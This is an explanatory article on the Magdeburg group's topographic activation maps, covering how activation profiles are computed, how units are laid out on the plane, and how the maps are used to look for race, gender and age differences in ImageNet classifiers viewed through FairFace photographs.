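# Topographic maps of neural network activations and their use in finding bias in image classifiers

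## What an activation map of a layer shows

A topographic activation map is a picture of the activity in one layer of an artificial neural network. Each point on the map stands for one element of the layer, and elements that respond alike lie close together. Colour shows whether a chosen group of inputs activates each element more or less than average. Valerie Krug, Sebastian Stober and colleagues at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg developed the method. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul et al., 2022) describes it. The group has applied the maps to image classifiers, networks that assign photographs to categories, partly to find out whether photographs of people of different race, gender or age produce different activity.

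### Units, layers and feature maps

A neural network consists of simple computing elements called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer produces good outputs. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers, and neurons in the same hidden layer are not connected to each other.

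In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every number from the layer before. Image classifiers rely mostly on convolutional layers, which instead learn small sets of weights called filters and apply each filter at every position of the image. A filter is often three positions wide and three high, and it can detect the same pattern wherever it occurs. Its output is a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values where the pattern is present. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input.

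VGG16, a widely used classifier, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has five pooling layers, each of which shrinks the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in every two-by-two block. For a single image, the second pooling layer outputs 128 feature maps of 56 by 56 values, or about 400,000 activations. Krug and her co-authors draw each feature map as one point on the plane, coloured by the map's average activation, instead of drawing every value. In what follows, a "unit" is whatever gets one point, which is a neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole feature map in a convolutional one.

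### Why the units have no natural order

A photograph makes sense as a picture because every pixel has fixed neighbours, but the units of a hidden layer have no such arrangement. Software stores them in some sequence, but *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) describes them as having "no inherent ordering", and any other sequence would work just as well.

A short calculation shows why. For a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, the output for an input $x$ is

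$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its constant, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. If each unit keeps its own $w$, $b$ and $a$, shuffling the units in any way only reorders the sum's $N$ terms, so $f(x)$ stays the same for every $x$. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this argument under its usual name, permutation symmetry.

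If two units have activations 2 and 3 and outgoing weights 3 and 2, the output is 2·3 + 3·2 = 12. Swapping the units, with their weights, changes the list of activations from 2, 3 to 3, 2, but the output is still 3·2 + 2·3 = 12.

The argument carries over to deep networks, for which *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the matrix form. Write the activations of layer $l$ as $h_l=\sigma(W_l h_{l-1}+b_l)$, and let $P_l$ be the matrix that shuffles that layer's units. Replace the weights $W_l$ by $P_l W_l P_{l-1}^{\top}$ and the constants $b_l$ by $P_l b_l$. If the previous layer now delivers its activations in shuffled order, as $P_{l-1}h_{l-1}$, then layer $l$ computes

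$$\sigma\big(P_l W_l P_{l-1}^{\top}P_{l-1}h_{l-1}+P_l b_l\big)=P_l\,\sigma\big(W_l h_{l-1}+b_l\big)=P_l h_l$$

The two inner matrices cancel because the transpose of a shuffle matrix undoes the shuffle. The outer one moves in front of $\sigma$ because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. Each layer therefore outputs the same values in a new order, and the next layer's weights are rearranged to match. Only the input and output must keep their original order, since each pixel and category label has a fixed meaning.

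*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes that the same holds for the channels of a convolutional network, that is, for its feature maps. The order of the feature maps within the stack carries no information, although the values inside each map take their order from the image.

The 128 units in a layer can be arranged in more than 10²¹⁵ orders without changing the classifier. If each unit were drawn as a coloured square in storage order, the pattern in the strip would depend on the random numbers from which training started. A readable picture therefore needs another basis for placing the units, and the Magdeburg method uses their activations.

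### The scalp map and its limits as a model

The visual style of the maps comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Krug's doctoral thesis, *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), describes the method she borrowed. A cap holds the electrodes at specified places on the head. Researchers draw the head from above, colour each electrode's place by the strength of its signal, and interpolate the colours between them. This produces a round, smoothly coloured disc on which active regions stand out.

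Krug also adopted averaging from EEG research. EEG recordings are noisy, so researchers present the same stimulus many times and average the recordings to isolate the response to it. A trained network always gives the same activations for the same image, so Krug instead averages over many images from one group to remove what is peculiar to each image.

Positions on an activation map do not have the physical meaning they have on an EEG map. Electrodes that are neighbours on an EEG map are also neighbours on the head, whereas units have no position until an algorithm assigns one. The colour between two units is only a visual aid, because there is nothing there to measure, while the colour between two electrodes estimates a voltage that could be measured. On a map of units, only which units lie near each other matters, so left, right, top and bottom have no meaning.

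Krug calls the link between such networks and brains "more of narrative nature" and values it partly as a way of communicating. One drawback she noticed is that neuroscientists tended to see real brain areas in the maps. People with only a general idea of brain activity found the maps more intuitive. These are informal impressions, and Krug leaves structured user studies to future work.

### Maps of units and maps of inputs

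Other researchers have also drawn maps of a layer's activations, and these maps can look related even though their points represent different things. In a map of units, each point is a unit. Its position stays fixed and its colour changes from one group of images to another, so the same spot in two pictures always refers to the same units of that layer. In a map of inputs, each point is an image or its activation vector (the list of activations it produces), and different groups of images appear in different places.

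Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) presented the Activation Atlas, a map of inputs, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They fed a million training images through the InceptionV1 classifier and kept the activation vector from one random position in each image. They then projected the vectors onto a plane, laid a grid over it and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they used feature visualization to generate a synthetic image that would produce roughly those activations. The atlas has regions of animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

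The people shown in one region of the atlas have strikingly uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. Elsewhere, they noticed that one detector seemed to respond to both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's teeth and mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the classifier's top answer to "great white shark". They caution that an atlas covers only the activations in the sample, and that atlases of two different models are hard to compare.

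Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) objected in *TopoAct* that averaging after the projection keeps any distortion the projection caused. Their system groups the activation vectors before any projection. It sorts them by length into overlapping ranges, finds clusters within each range, and connects clusters that share members. The branches and loops of the resulting graph summarise the shape of the whole set of vectors. A branch can mark where images of two classes begin to separate.

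A map of inputs can show which images produce similar activations in a layer and, with feature visualization, what those images have in common. A map of units can show which sets of units respond more strongly or weakly to one group of images than to the others, and how large those sets are. It cannot by itself show what pattern the units detect.

### Bias inside a network and bias in its decisions

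Representational bias is a systematic difference between groups in a network's internal activations. Output bias is a systematic difference in its decisions, such as a higher error rate for one group. In *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps* (2023), Krug, Olson and Stober study representational bias and contrast their work with research on output bias. Similarly, in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues separate biases intrinsic to a model from biases in the tasks that people later use it for.

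"Bias" in the first sense is descriptive and does not imply a fault. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) points out that a lender who must ignore race would want activations that do not differ by race, while a system that suggests personalised medical treatment may need to distinguish between groups. Krug's thesis also stresses that a difference inside the network may not affect its decisions.

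Internal differences matter mainly because developers reuse networks. Training a large classifier from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers start with one that is already trained, usually on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set holds about a million images in a thousand categories. They remove the last layer or layers, keep the rest as a feature extractor that turns any photograph into a list of activations, and train a small new network on those activations for their own task. If the activations already separate people by age or race, the new network can pick up that separation even if nobody intended it.

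ImageNet can be a source of such differences even though very few of its categories describe people. Carter and colleagues observe that people appear in many of the photographs, holding hammers or wearing bow ties.

### The networks and the face photographs

The Magdeburg experiments on faces use three classifiers trained on ImageNet:

- **VGG16** is a plain stack of convolutional layers with pooling layers in between and fully connected layers at the end. It has about 138 million weights.
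- **ResNet50** adds shortcuts, so that some layers receive the sum of the previous layer's output and that of an earlier one. It has 16 blocks of this kind.
- **InceptionV3** sends the same input through several filter sizes side by side and joins the results. It does so in 11 successive modules.

The photographs come from FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 face images, most of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It is designed to balance race, gender and age so that others can test systems for bias. Each image has one of seven race labels (Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino Hispanic, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White), one of nine age bands from 0–2 to over 70, and one of two gender labels. The three classifiers do not predict any of these labels and were not trained on any of the images.

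### The procedure in order

To make a set of maps for one layer, Krug and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Choose the groups of images to compare, such as the seven race labels. Any set of images can be a group, whether or not the network has a category for it.
2. Run the images through the network and record the layer's activations. Average them within each group and subtract the average over all groups. The result is the group's activation profile, which the authors call a Neuron Activation Profile (NAP).
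3. Place the units on a plane so that units with similar values across the groups lie close together. The preferred tool is UMAP, a method that projects high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours near.
4. Spread the units out evenly by treating them as particles that attract and repel one another. The positions that result are the layout, and all groups share it.
5. Colour the layout once for each group: red where the group activates a unit more than average, blue where it does so less, white where there is no difference. Fill the space between units by interpolation, and use the same colour scale for every group.
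6. Compare the maps with one another, and with maps of groups drawn at random, which show how much difference chance alone produces.

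## Choosing groups of images and averaging their activations

A map can only show differences between the groups chosen for comparison, in the chosen layer. Both choices come before the drawing and affect the result more than the drawing does.

### Which layer

Software packages differ on what counts as a layer. Some treat the weighted sums and the non-linear function as one layer and some as two, and a single named layer can contain a block of smaller ones. Krug recommends recording activations after the non-linear function. For a block that works as a module, such as an Inception module, she takes only the block's final output. She leaves out layers that add no information after training, such as batch normalization, which only rescales the previous layer's output, and dropout, which switches off random neurons only during training.

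Krug and Stober chose layers this way for the three ImageNet classifiers. In VGG16 they used the first fully connected layer and the five pooling layers, because pooling limits what reaches the rest of the network. In ResNet50 they used the outputs of all 16 blocks and the first and last pooling layers. In InceptionV3 they used the outputs of the 11 modules and the pooling layers just before and after them. Including the input and output, they used 8 layers for VGG16, 20 for ResNet50 and 15 for InceptionV3.

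Each layer has its own profiles and map. Activation ranges differ between layers, so a difference of 0.5 may be large in one layer and trivial in another.

### Which groups

Images can be grouped by the network's own categories or by outside labels such as those of FairFace. Krug also suggests grouping them by the network's mistakes. For example, one group might contain sneakers that the network classified correctly and another sneakers that it misclassified as ankle boots. Groups may overlap and need not cover the whole collection.

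Averaging removes what is peculiar to each image, so a group is only useful if its images share something. Krug's example of a poor group is musical instruments. A piano, a flute and a drum share no visual feature, so their average describes none of them well. Splitting such a group automatically is difficult. Clustering the raw images sorts them by pixel values instead of by meaning. Clustering the activations requires choosing a layer, but early layers hold only simple patterns, and late ones may separate little except the network's own categories.

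The average of a mixed group can also describe only part of the group. In a speech recognition network, Krug found that the average for the letter "a" looked more like the vowel in "cat" than the one in "father". She inferred that the "cat" pronunciation was more common in the recordings and dominated the average. Similarly, if most photographs under a race label show young adults, they could dominate that label's average.

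FairFace was designed to be balanced, but its training set contains 25,598 people aged 20–29 and only 842 over 70. When Krug and Stober combined the race, age and gender labels, they obtained 126 groups ranging from 22 images (Middle Eastern women over 70) to 2,972 (White women aged 20–29). They drew at most 640 images from each group. This reduced the imbalance, but the small groups stayed small, and chance has more influence on their averages.

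### From averages to activation profiles

Suppose there are $G$ groups and a fully connected layer of $N$ units. Let $a_j(x)$ be the activation of unit $j$ for image $x$, and let group $g$ contain $n_g$ images. The group's mean activation at that unit is

$$\bar a_{g,j}=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{x\in g}a_j(x)$$

The overall mean $m_j$ is the average of these group means, and the activation profile is what remains after subtracting it:

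$$m_j=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\bar a_{g,j}\qquad\qquad p_{g,j}=\bar a_{g,j}-m_j$$

Krug and colleagues stack the profiles into a matrix with $G$ rows and $N$ columns. Each row is one group's profile and sets the colours of that group's map. Each column contains one unit's values across all the groups, and the layout algorithm compares columns to determine which units to place near each other.

Take three groups of equal size and a layer of four units:

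| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of group A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean of group B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean of group C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Overall mean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Profile of A | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Profile of B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Profile of C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 4 is the most active unit for every group, but its profile is zero throughout because its average activation is the same for each group. On the maps it would be white, like a unit that never responds to anything.

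The subtraction deliberately removes activity that all groups share, so that differences between them are easier to see. Krug altered 20 neurons in a small digit classifier so that they were highly active for every digit. In the plain averages, these neurons looked much the same for all ten digits. The subtraction revealed that they were somewhat less active for 4 and 9 and somewhat more active for 3 and 5.

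Groups A and B both have −1 at unit 3 and would appear blue there, although nothing about A or B is unusual. Their mean activation of 1 is below average only because group C has 4. If we drop C from the comparison, the overall mean at unit 3 falls to 1 and the blue disappears from both maps, even though the network and the photographs of A and B haven't changed. A profile always describes a group relative to the other groups in the comparison. Krug therefore suggests bringing out small differences among a few similar groups by computing the profiles from those groups alone.

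### Profiles of feature maps

In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole feature map, so each group mean is a grid. Krug and colleagues average the grids position by position and subtract the overall mean in the same way. They then flatten each grid into a list of width × height values and join the lists from all the groups end to end. With three groups and 2 by 2 feature maps, each unit would have 12 values, four from each group.

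Real layers give much longer lists. At the second pooling layer of VGG16, the seven race groups give 56 × 56 × 7 = 21,952 values for each of the 128 units. The matrix now has one row for each combination of group and position, and still has one column per unit.

Keeping the positions lets the layout separate feature maps that have the same average activations. For example, one filter might respond to the top of a face and another to the bottom, with the same average strength for every group, but their long lists of activations would still differ. Each feature map is reduced to a single number only later, when the topographic map is coloured.

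### Two groups always give opposite profiles

With only two groups, the subtraction has a consequence that is easy to mistake for a discovery. Call the mean activations of some unit $a$ for the first group and $b$ for the second. The overall mean is $(a+b)/2$, so the profiles are

$$p_A=a-\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{a-b}{2}\qquad\qquad p_B=b-\frac{a+b}{2}=-\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Whatever $a$ and $b$ are, one profile is exactly the negative of the other at every unit, so wherever one map is red the other is equally blue. Splitting the photographs at random into two equal groups would also produce opposite maps. In their 2023 study of bias, Krug and colleagues describe the near-inverse maps for the Female and Male groups in VGG16 as expected for a binary grouping. The opposition follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence of how the network represents gender. Only the size of the difference, $|a-b|/2$,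 can be informative, and only when compared with the differences between random groups.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in brain scans. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated the responses of 100 small volumes of brain tissue to faces and houses. They made the two response patterns mildly alike, with a correlation of about 0.3, but subtracting the mean changed the correlation to −1. They point out that some researchers had interpreted such negative correlations as evidence of opposing brain activity.

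The effect weakens with more groups but does not disappear. The profiles of $G$ groups add up to zero at every unit, so they cannot all point the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for profiles that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. If the profiles all have the same magnitude, the average cosine similarity between pairs is $-1/(G-1)$, which is −1 for two groups, −0.5 for three and about −0.17 for seven.

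An example in Krug's thesis illustrates the point. She takes three groups with mean activations (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 2.0) on two units and measures cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity. The three distances lie between 0.004 and 0.121 before the subtraction and between 1.290 and 1.685 afterwards. Krug counts this as a benefit because the groups are easier to distinguish. But the new distances average 1.49, almost exactly the 1.5 that any three equally strong profiles would average after the subtraction. The first and third groups, which pointed in nearly the same direction before, now seem to be opposed. The straight-line (Euclidean) distances between the groups do not change.

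Garrido and colleagues recommend working with the original data where possible. Without the subtraction, however, unit 4's strong but uniform activity would again dominate every activation map. A reasonable compromise is to keep the subtraction for the maps and to check any claim that two groups are "opposite" against the original group means.

### Which average to subtract

When groups differ in size, "the overall mean" can refer to two different numbers. Krug's thesis uses the plain average of the group means by default, as in the formula above. The 2025 paper by Krug and Stober instead weights each group by its number of images:

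$$m_j^{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_g n_g\,\bar a_{g,j}}{\sum_g n_g}$$

Averaging the group averages gives the same result as averaging over all the images at once if the groups are equal in size, as in the four-unit example.

te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016), in *When size matters*, discuss this choice for surveys and give a simple illustration. Three categories have means of 2, 3 and 10. Their unweighted mean is 5, but if 80% of the observations fall in the last category and 10% in each of the others, the weighted mean is 8.5. Read as activations, these figures would give profiles of −3, −2 and 5 with the unweighted mean, and −6.5, −5.5 and 1.5 with the weighted one. The large group goes from strikingly red to nearly white, while the small groups become a much deeper blue.

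Krug prefers the unweighted mean partly because one very large group would otherwise skew the reference towards its own average. It also saves computing time because it doesn't require averaging over the complete collection. The drawback is that a small group influences the reference as much as a large one, even when the small group's own average is unreliable.

Unlike an unweighted mean, the weighted mean stays the same when researchers regroup the same images. Krug and Stober also merged their 126 groups into larger ones, such as all women or everyone in one age band, and subtracted the same mean from all of them, so every map has the same zero point.

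Weighting does not remove the mirror effect. With two groups, the profiles still have opposite signs at every unit, but the smaller group's values are further from zero. This difference is small when the groups are similar in size. In a body mass index survey used by te Grotenhuis and colleagues, with 1,561 men and 1,753 women, the deviations from the mean were 0.24 and −0.24 without weighting, and 0.26 and −0.23 with it.

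te Grotenhuis and colleagues recommend weighting when the group sizes reflect something relevant in the population. The sizes of the FairFace groups reflect how the dataset was put together and the cap of 640, so on this criterion the case for weighting is weak. Fortunately, the choice cannot create or hide a difference between two groups. Subtracting one profile from another gives $p_{A,j}-p_{B,j}=\bar a_{A,j}-\bar a_{B,j}$, and the overall mean cancels. It affects only which activation counts as white.

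### Aligning the inputs

Averaging feature maps position by position assumes that the relevant pattern is in roughly the same place in every image. Krug tested what happens when it is not, using MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. She made two versions in which each 28-by-28-pixel digit sits in a blank square of 56 by 56 pixels. In "padded" MNIST the digit is always in the centre, and in "shifted" MNIST it is at a random position. She trained a separate classifier on each version, and they classified 98.2% and 96.0% of test images correctly. But the average of the shifted images was a blur with no recognisable digit.

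If the position of the pattern is unknown, saliency can help locate it. Krug computes the saliency of each activation, which is how much a small change in that activation would change the network's highest output. She then shifts the grid to put the most salient position in the centre, cuts off values that move past the edge and fills the gap on the opposite side with zeros. She shifts values only within each feature map, because moving them between maps would make it impossible to tell which unit they came from.

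The group developed this step for speech, where the same sound can occur at any moment in a recording. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021) explains that one of the group's earlier methods sorted each feature map's averages by size, which made the result independent of when a sound occurred but discarded the timing information. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) instead centres each recording where saliency multiplied by activation is highest. It multiplies by activation because an output can be very sensitive to inactive neurons.

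On shifted MNIST, alignment made most digits recognisable again, though some only after subtracting the overall mean. The average for the seven showed two overlapping sevens, because the network located some sevens by the foot of the long stroke and others by the corner at the top. The nine remained unrecognisable, and Krug suspects that the network had learned no features of a nine and used that category for whatever did not look like another digit.

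Speech allowed a stricter test, because the TIMIT recordings mark when each speech sound occurs. In a six-layer network, the sound the network predicted was at the centre of the clip in 3.7% of cases before alignment and 59.3% afterwards. Allowing an error of 16 milliseconds raised this to 80.3%. In a 12-layer network, alignment raised the figure only from 3.6% to 38.8%. Krug attributes the weaker result to overfitting, arguing that the larger network had memorised details of its training recordings and did not need to use the sound itself.

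Alignment by saliency therefore reflects whatever the network has learned, good or bad, and Krug recommends it only when the data cannot be aligned another way. Another problem is that some saliency methods gave almost the same picture after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, according to work by Adebayo and colleagues that the 2021 speech paper cites.

Poor alignment should disturb a topographic map's layout more than its colours. A feature map's average sets its colour, and that average hardly changes when a pattern moves within the grid.

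### How many images a group needs

Running every image through a large network is expensive, so Krug examined how well a random sample can stand in for a whole group. She drew samples ranging from a single image to 56% of an MNIST class, which has about 6,000 training images. First she compared the resulting average images by eye, using the digit zero:

| Data | Share of the class needed for a close visual match |
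|---|---|
| Padded MNIST | about 1% (some 60 images) |
| Shifted MNIST, aligned by saliency | 1.8% for a very similar result, 10% for an indistinguishable one |
| Shifted MNIST, not aligned | 56.2% (over 3,000 images) |

Averaging requires more images when the images in a group vary more. For example, the digit two, which people write in more ways, required a larger sample than zero.

Krug then drew 100 random samples of each size and measured how far their profiles were from the full ones. Padded digits again did best and unaligned shifted digits worst, but the gap was narrower than it had looked. Averaging unaligned digits leaves values close to zero, so even a poor sample's profile has a small absolute error. Relative to the size of the values, the errors for unaligned digits were much larger.

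Krug used TIMIT to test whether to sample a fixed number of examples from each group or a fixed share, because MNIST classes are too similar in size to compare the two. The TIMIT groups were speech sounds with between 99 and 23,556 examples each. She again drew 100 random samples of each size. Samples with the same number of examples gave similar errors in large and small groups, whereas samples with the same share gave lower errors in large groups. She concludes that a fixed number per group works better.

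This agrees with elementary statistics. The uncertainty of an average depends on how many examples are averaged and how much they vary. The size of the whole group hardly matters unless the sample includes most of it. A tenth of the smallest TIMIT group is about 10 examples, while a tenth of the largest is more than 2,300.

Krug found no clear link in TIMIT between the variation within a group and the sample it needed, but the groups she compared varied almost equally. The contrast between padded and shifted digits is better evidence that variation matters, so the figure of 60 images does not apply to faces, which differ in pose, lighting and background as well as in the attribute of interest. For FairFace, Krug used 500 images per group in her thesis. The average for the smallest of the 126 combined groups is the most doubtful, because its 22 photographs would be a small sample even for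 centred digits.

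## Placing the units on the plane

A layout method reduces each unit's list of profile values to two coordinates. Krug and colleagues compared 11 layout methods. Five use existing techniques for projecting data or drawing graphs, one moves the units by simulated forces, and five project the units first and then use forces to spread them more evenly. They chose UMAP followed by this spreading step and used it for their maps of faces.

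### Measuring how alike two units are

The units' positions on the plane depend on the distance measure. In the earlier four-unit example, the units had profile values of (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 2) and (0, 0, 0) across groups A, B and C. The Euclidean distance between any two of the first three units is 2.83. Cosine distance depends only on the pattern of the values, not their overall size. It is 2, the maximum, between units 1 and 2, because they respond in opposite ways, and 1 between unit 3 and each of them. Cosine distance is undefined for unit 4, because a list of zeros has no direction.

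Krug and her co-authors use Euclidean distance for the self-organizing map and cosine distance for the co-activation graph and the forces. They don't name a measure for UMAP, but the software they use defaults to Euclidean distance.

When the overall mean is unweighted, subtracting it makes each unit's values add up to zero across the groups, so the cosine similarity of two units in a fully connected layer equals the Pearson correlation of their group means. The subtraction also removes one dimension. With two groups, each unit in such a layer has a value and its negative, so all the units lie on a straight line and the map's second dimension is unused. With three groups, the units occupy a plane. With ten groups, such as the ten digits, they occupy up to nine dimensions, and any flat layout must distort some of the distances between them.

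### Earlier maps of neurons

The idea of placing neurons by the similarity of their activations is older than the Magdeburg maps. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, drew what they called neuron projections and believed they were the first to show artificial neurons this way. They recorded a layer's activations for 2,000 test images and computed the Pearson correlation $r_{ij}$ of every pair of neurons across those images. They then defined the dissimilarity of the pair as

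$$d_{ij}=1-|r_{ij}|$$

Multidimensional scaling turns the dissimilarities into positions, preserving all the pairwise distances, including large ones, as closely as possible. It was chosen over t-SNE, which mainly preserves near neighbours, because in preliminary tests it gave a more coherent picture of the neurons that matter for a particular class.

For a network trained on MNIST digits, the cloud of points showed no clear pattern at first. Rauber and his co-authors then coloured each neuron by how well its activation separates images of an eight from images of other digits. The neurons that did this best lay next to each other, whereas before training they were scattered across the projection. On photographs of house numbers, the neurons of the last hidden layer fell almost completely into groups, each associated with one digit, although the projection did not use the digit labels.

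Unlike the later method, the formula uses the absolute value of the correlation. Two neurons that always respond in opposite ways have a correlation of −1 and a dissimilarity of 0, so they share a place on a neuron projection. This is useful for finding neurons that carry the same information. On a topographic activation map, it would put red units on top of blue ones and break up the coloured regions, so the Magdeburg group needs a measure that keeps opposites apart. The group also compares averages over groups of images, whereas Rauber and colleagues compared responses to single images.

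### Five existing methods

A self-organizing map is a grid of vectors fitted to a set of data. For each data point, the algorithm finds the nearest vector and moves it closer to the point. It also moves that vector's neighbours on the grid, with smaller moves for those further away, so nearby grid positions come to represent similar data. Here the data points are the units of the network under study. For $N$ units, Krug and colleagues use a square grid with $\lfloor\sqrt{N}+1\rfloor$ positions on each side, which gives 12 by 12 for a layer of 128 units. They train the map for 10 passes through the units, then assign each unit to the position with the nearest vector. They arrange units that share a position on a circle around it, with a radius of 0.2 grid steps.

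To build the co-activation graph, Krug and her co-authors compute the cosine similarity of every pair of units and draw an edge between the most similar 7.5% of pairs. A layer of 128 units has 8,128 pairs, so about 610 of them get an edge. They chose the threshold by checking how well connected the graphs were for several small networks. Some units may form separate islands, so the procedure links each island to the largest one by joining the most similar pair of units between the two. The Fruchterman-Reingold algorithm then lays out the graph by pulling linked units together and pushing all units apart. The layout does not depend on how similar two linked units are.

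Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the units' profile values vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. A unit's positions along these two directions are its coordinates. The method is linear and gives the same result every time.

The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are non-linear. t-SNE converts the distances between units into probabilities that are high for close neighbours and almost zero for the rest. It then moves the points on the plane until the probabilities computed from their new distances match the original ones as well as possible. Krug and colleagues start it from the PCA coordinates to make it more stable. UMAP links each unit to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the points on the plane by pulling linked units together and pushing randomly chosen pairs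 apart.

### How gaps mislead the eye

On a map, colour fills the space between the units, so a unit with more empty space around it colours a larger area. Krug shows this effect in the map for the digit zero from a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on MNIST. In the t-SNE layout, the most active units sat in the centre with empty areas around them. Interpolation spread their red into these areas, which gave the false impression that most of the layer's units were highly active for a zero.

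The density of units varied most with t-SNE and UMAP. The co-activation graph packed units that were active together into tight clumps. PCA and the self-organizing map spaced the units fairly evenly in this example, though Krug warns that other data or settings could change that. However, the self-organizing map split sets of similar units into several separate regions, because its training does not prevent distant parts of the grid from representing the same kind of unit.

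When the units are evenly spaced, the area of a region is a fair guide to how many units it contains. A red region covering a quarter of the disc represents about a quarter of the units. The maps are 100 pixels wide, so a full disc covers about 7,854 pixels, or about 61 for each of 128 units. In the fifth pooling layer of VGG16, which has 512 feature maps, each feature map would have about 15 pixels.

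### The spreading formula

Spreading treats the units as particles that attract and repel one another. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between units $i$ and $j$ on the plane. Krug and colleagues give the force on unit $i$ in their 2023 paper as an average over all the other units:

$$f(i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left[\frac{1.5}{(d_{ij}+1)^3}-15\,e^{-d_{ij}/2}\right]$$

The first term is attraction and the second is repulsion. The formula gives only the strength of the force, so each term has to act along the line between the two units to move a unit. The procedure repeats the adjustment 1,000 times. Krug and Stober used the same constants and number of steps in 2025.

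Attraction is supposed to close gaps, and repulsion to stop two units from occupying the same spot. Putting in some distances shows how unequal the two are:

| Distance | Attraction | Repulsion | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 15 | −13.5 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 9.1 | −8.9 |
| 5 | 0.0069 | 1.23 | −1.22 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.00016 | 0.00068 | −0.00052 |
| 24 | 0.000096 | 0.000092 | +0.000004 |
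| 30 | 0.000050 | 0.000005 | +0.000046 |

Repulsion dominates until the units are almost 24 apart. Beyond that they attract each other, but the net attraction never exceeds about 0.00005. Even if each step moved a unit by the full force, 1,000 steps would move it only 0.05. So gaps close almost entirely because crowded units push one another into them. The whole layout expands, and Krug and her co-authors then rescale its coordinates to run from 0 to 1. Pushing outwards in every direction also tends to make the outline round, which suits a map modelled on the scalp.

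The formula does not use activations, so once spreading starts, units move only according to where the others are. A gap between two clusters in the UMAP projection may reflect a real difference in how the units respond, but spreading erases the gap. Units at the edges of the two clusters can then end up as neighbours even though they respond differently.

Results may also depend on the scale of the starting layout, because the constants refer to absolute distances and the layout is rescaled only at the end. PCA coordinates scale with the profile values. In a layer where all profile values are below 0.1, the units would start very close together, with almost the maximum repulsion between every pair. UMAP coordinates usually cover a much wider range.

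Krug and her co-authors call this step particle swarm optimization (PSO), but it lacks the main features of the standard algorithm. In standard PSO, each particle is a candidate solution that moves towards the best position it has found so far and the best one the whole swarm has found. The published equations include no memory of best positions and no score to optimize. They describe a force-directed layout, a family of methods that includes Fruchterman-Reingold. In her thesis, Krug acknowledges that this is "not a typical PSO" because the particles have no common goal, and says she modeled it on a PSO variant with attraction and repulsion. The 2023 and 2025 papers simply describe particles that attract and repel each other.

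The equations also leave out how far a force of a given strength moves a unit in one step. Anyone reproducing the maps needs to get that number from the group's public code, which is called ANN-topomaps for the 2022 and 2023 papers and iNNtrospect for the 2025 paper.

### Placing units by force alone

The sixth method uses no projection. It starts the units at random positions and applies two forces at once. The local force is the spreading formula, and the global force depends on how similar the units' activations are. If $\delta$ is the cosine distance between two units' profiles and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest such distance in the layer, the published global force is

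$$f_{\text{glob}}=1.5\left(1-\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\max}^{3}}\right)-0.5\,e^{-\delta/2}$$

which the procedure again averages over all the other units. The balance between the two forces shifts over the 1,000 steps. The local force has a weight of only 0.2% at the start, reaches half at about step 333 and exceeds 95% just before step 500. Similarity should therefore shape the layout first and spacing later.

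According to the 2022 paper, the global force makes similar units attract and dissimilar units repel each other, but the printed formula makes every pair attract about equally. If the largest distance is 2, the net force is 1.00 for identical units, 1.01 for units at a distance of 1, and 0.94 for exact opposites. If the exponent applied to the whole fraction, as $(\delta/\delta_{\max})^3$, the force between opposites would be −0.18, and they would repel each other as described. The most likely explanation is that the exponent was misplaced in print, though the thesis prints the same formula. If the software also uses the printed formula, that would help explain why the method performed so poorly.

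In the map for the digit zero, this method spaced the units most evenly of the original six methods, but it left several inactive units inside active regions. Krug thinks the two goals interfere with each other and says the method's constants need careful balancing.

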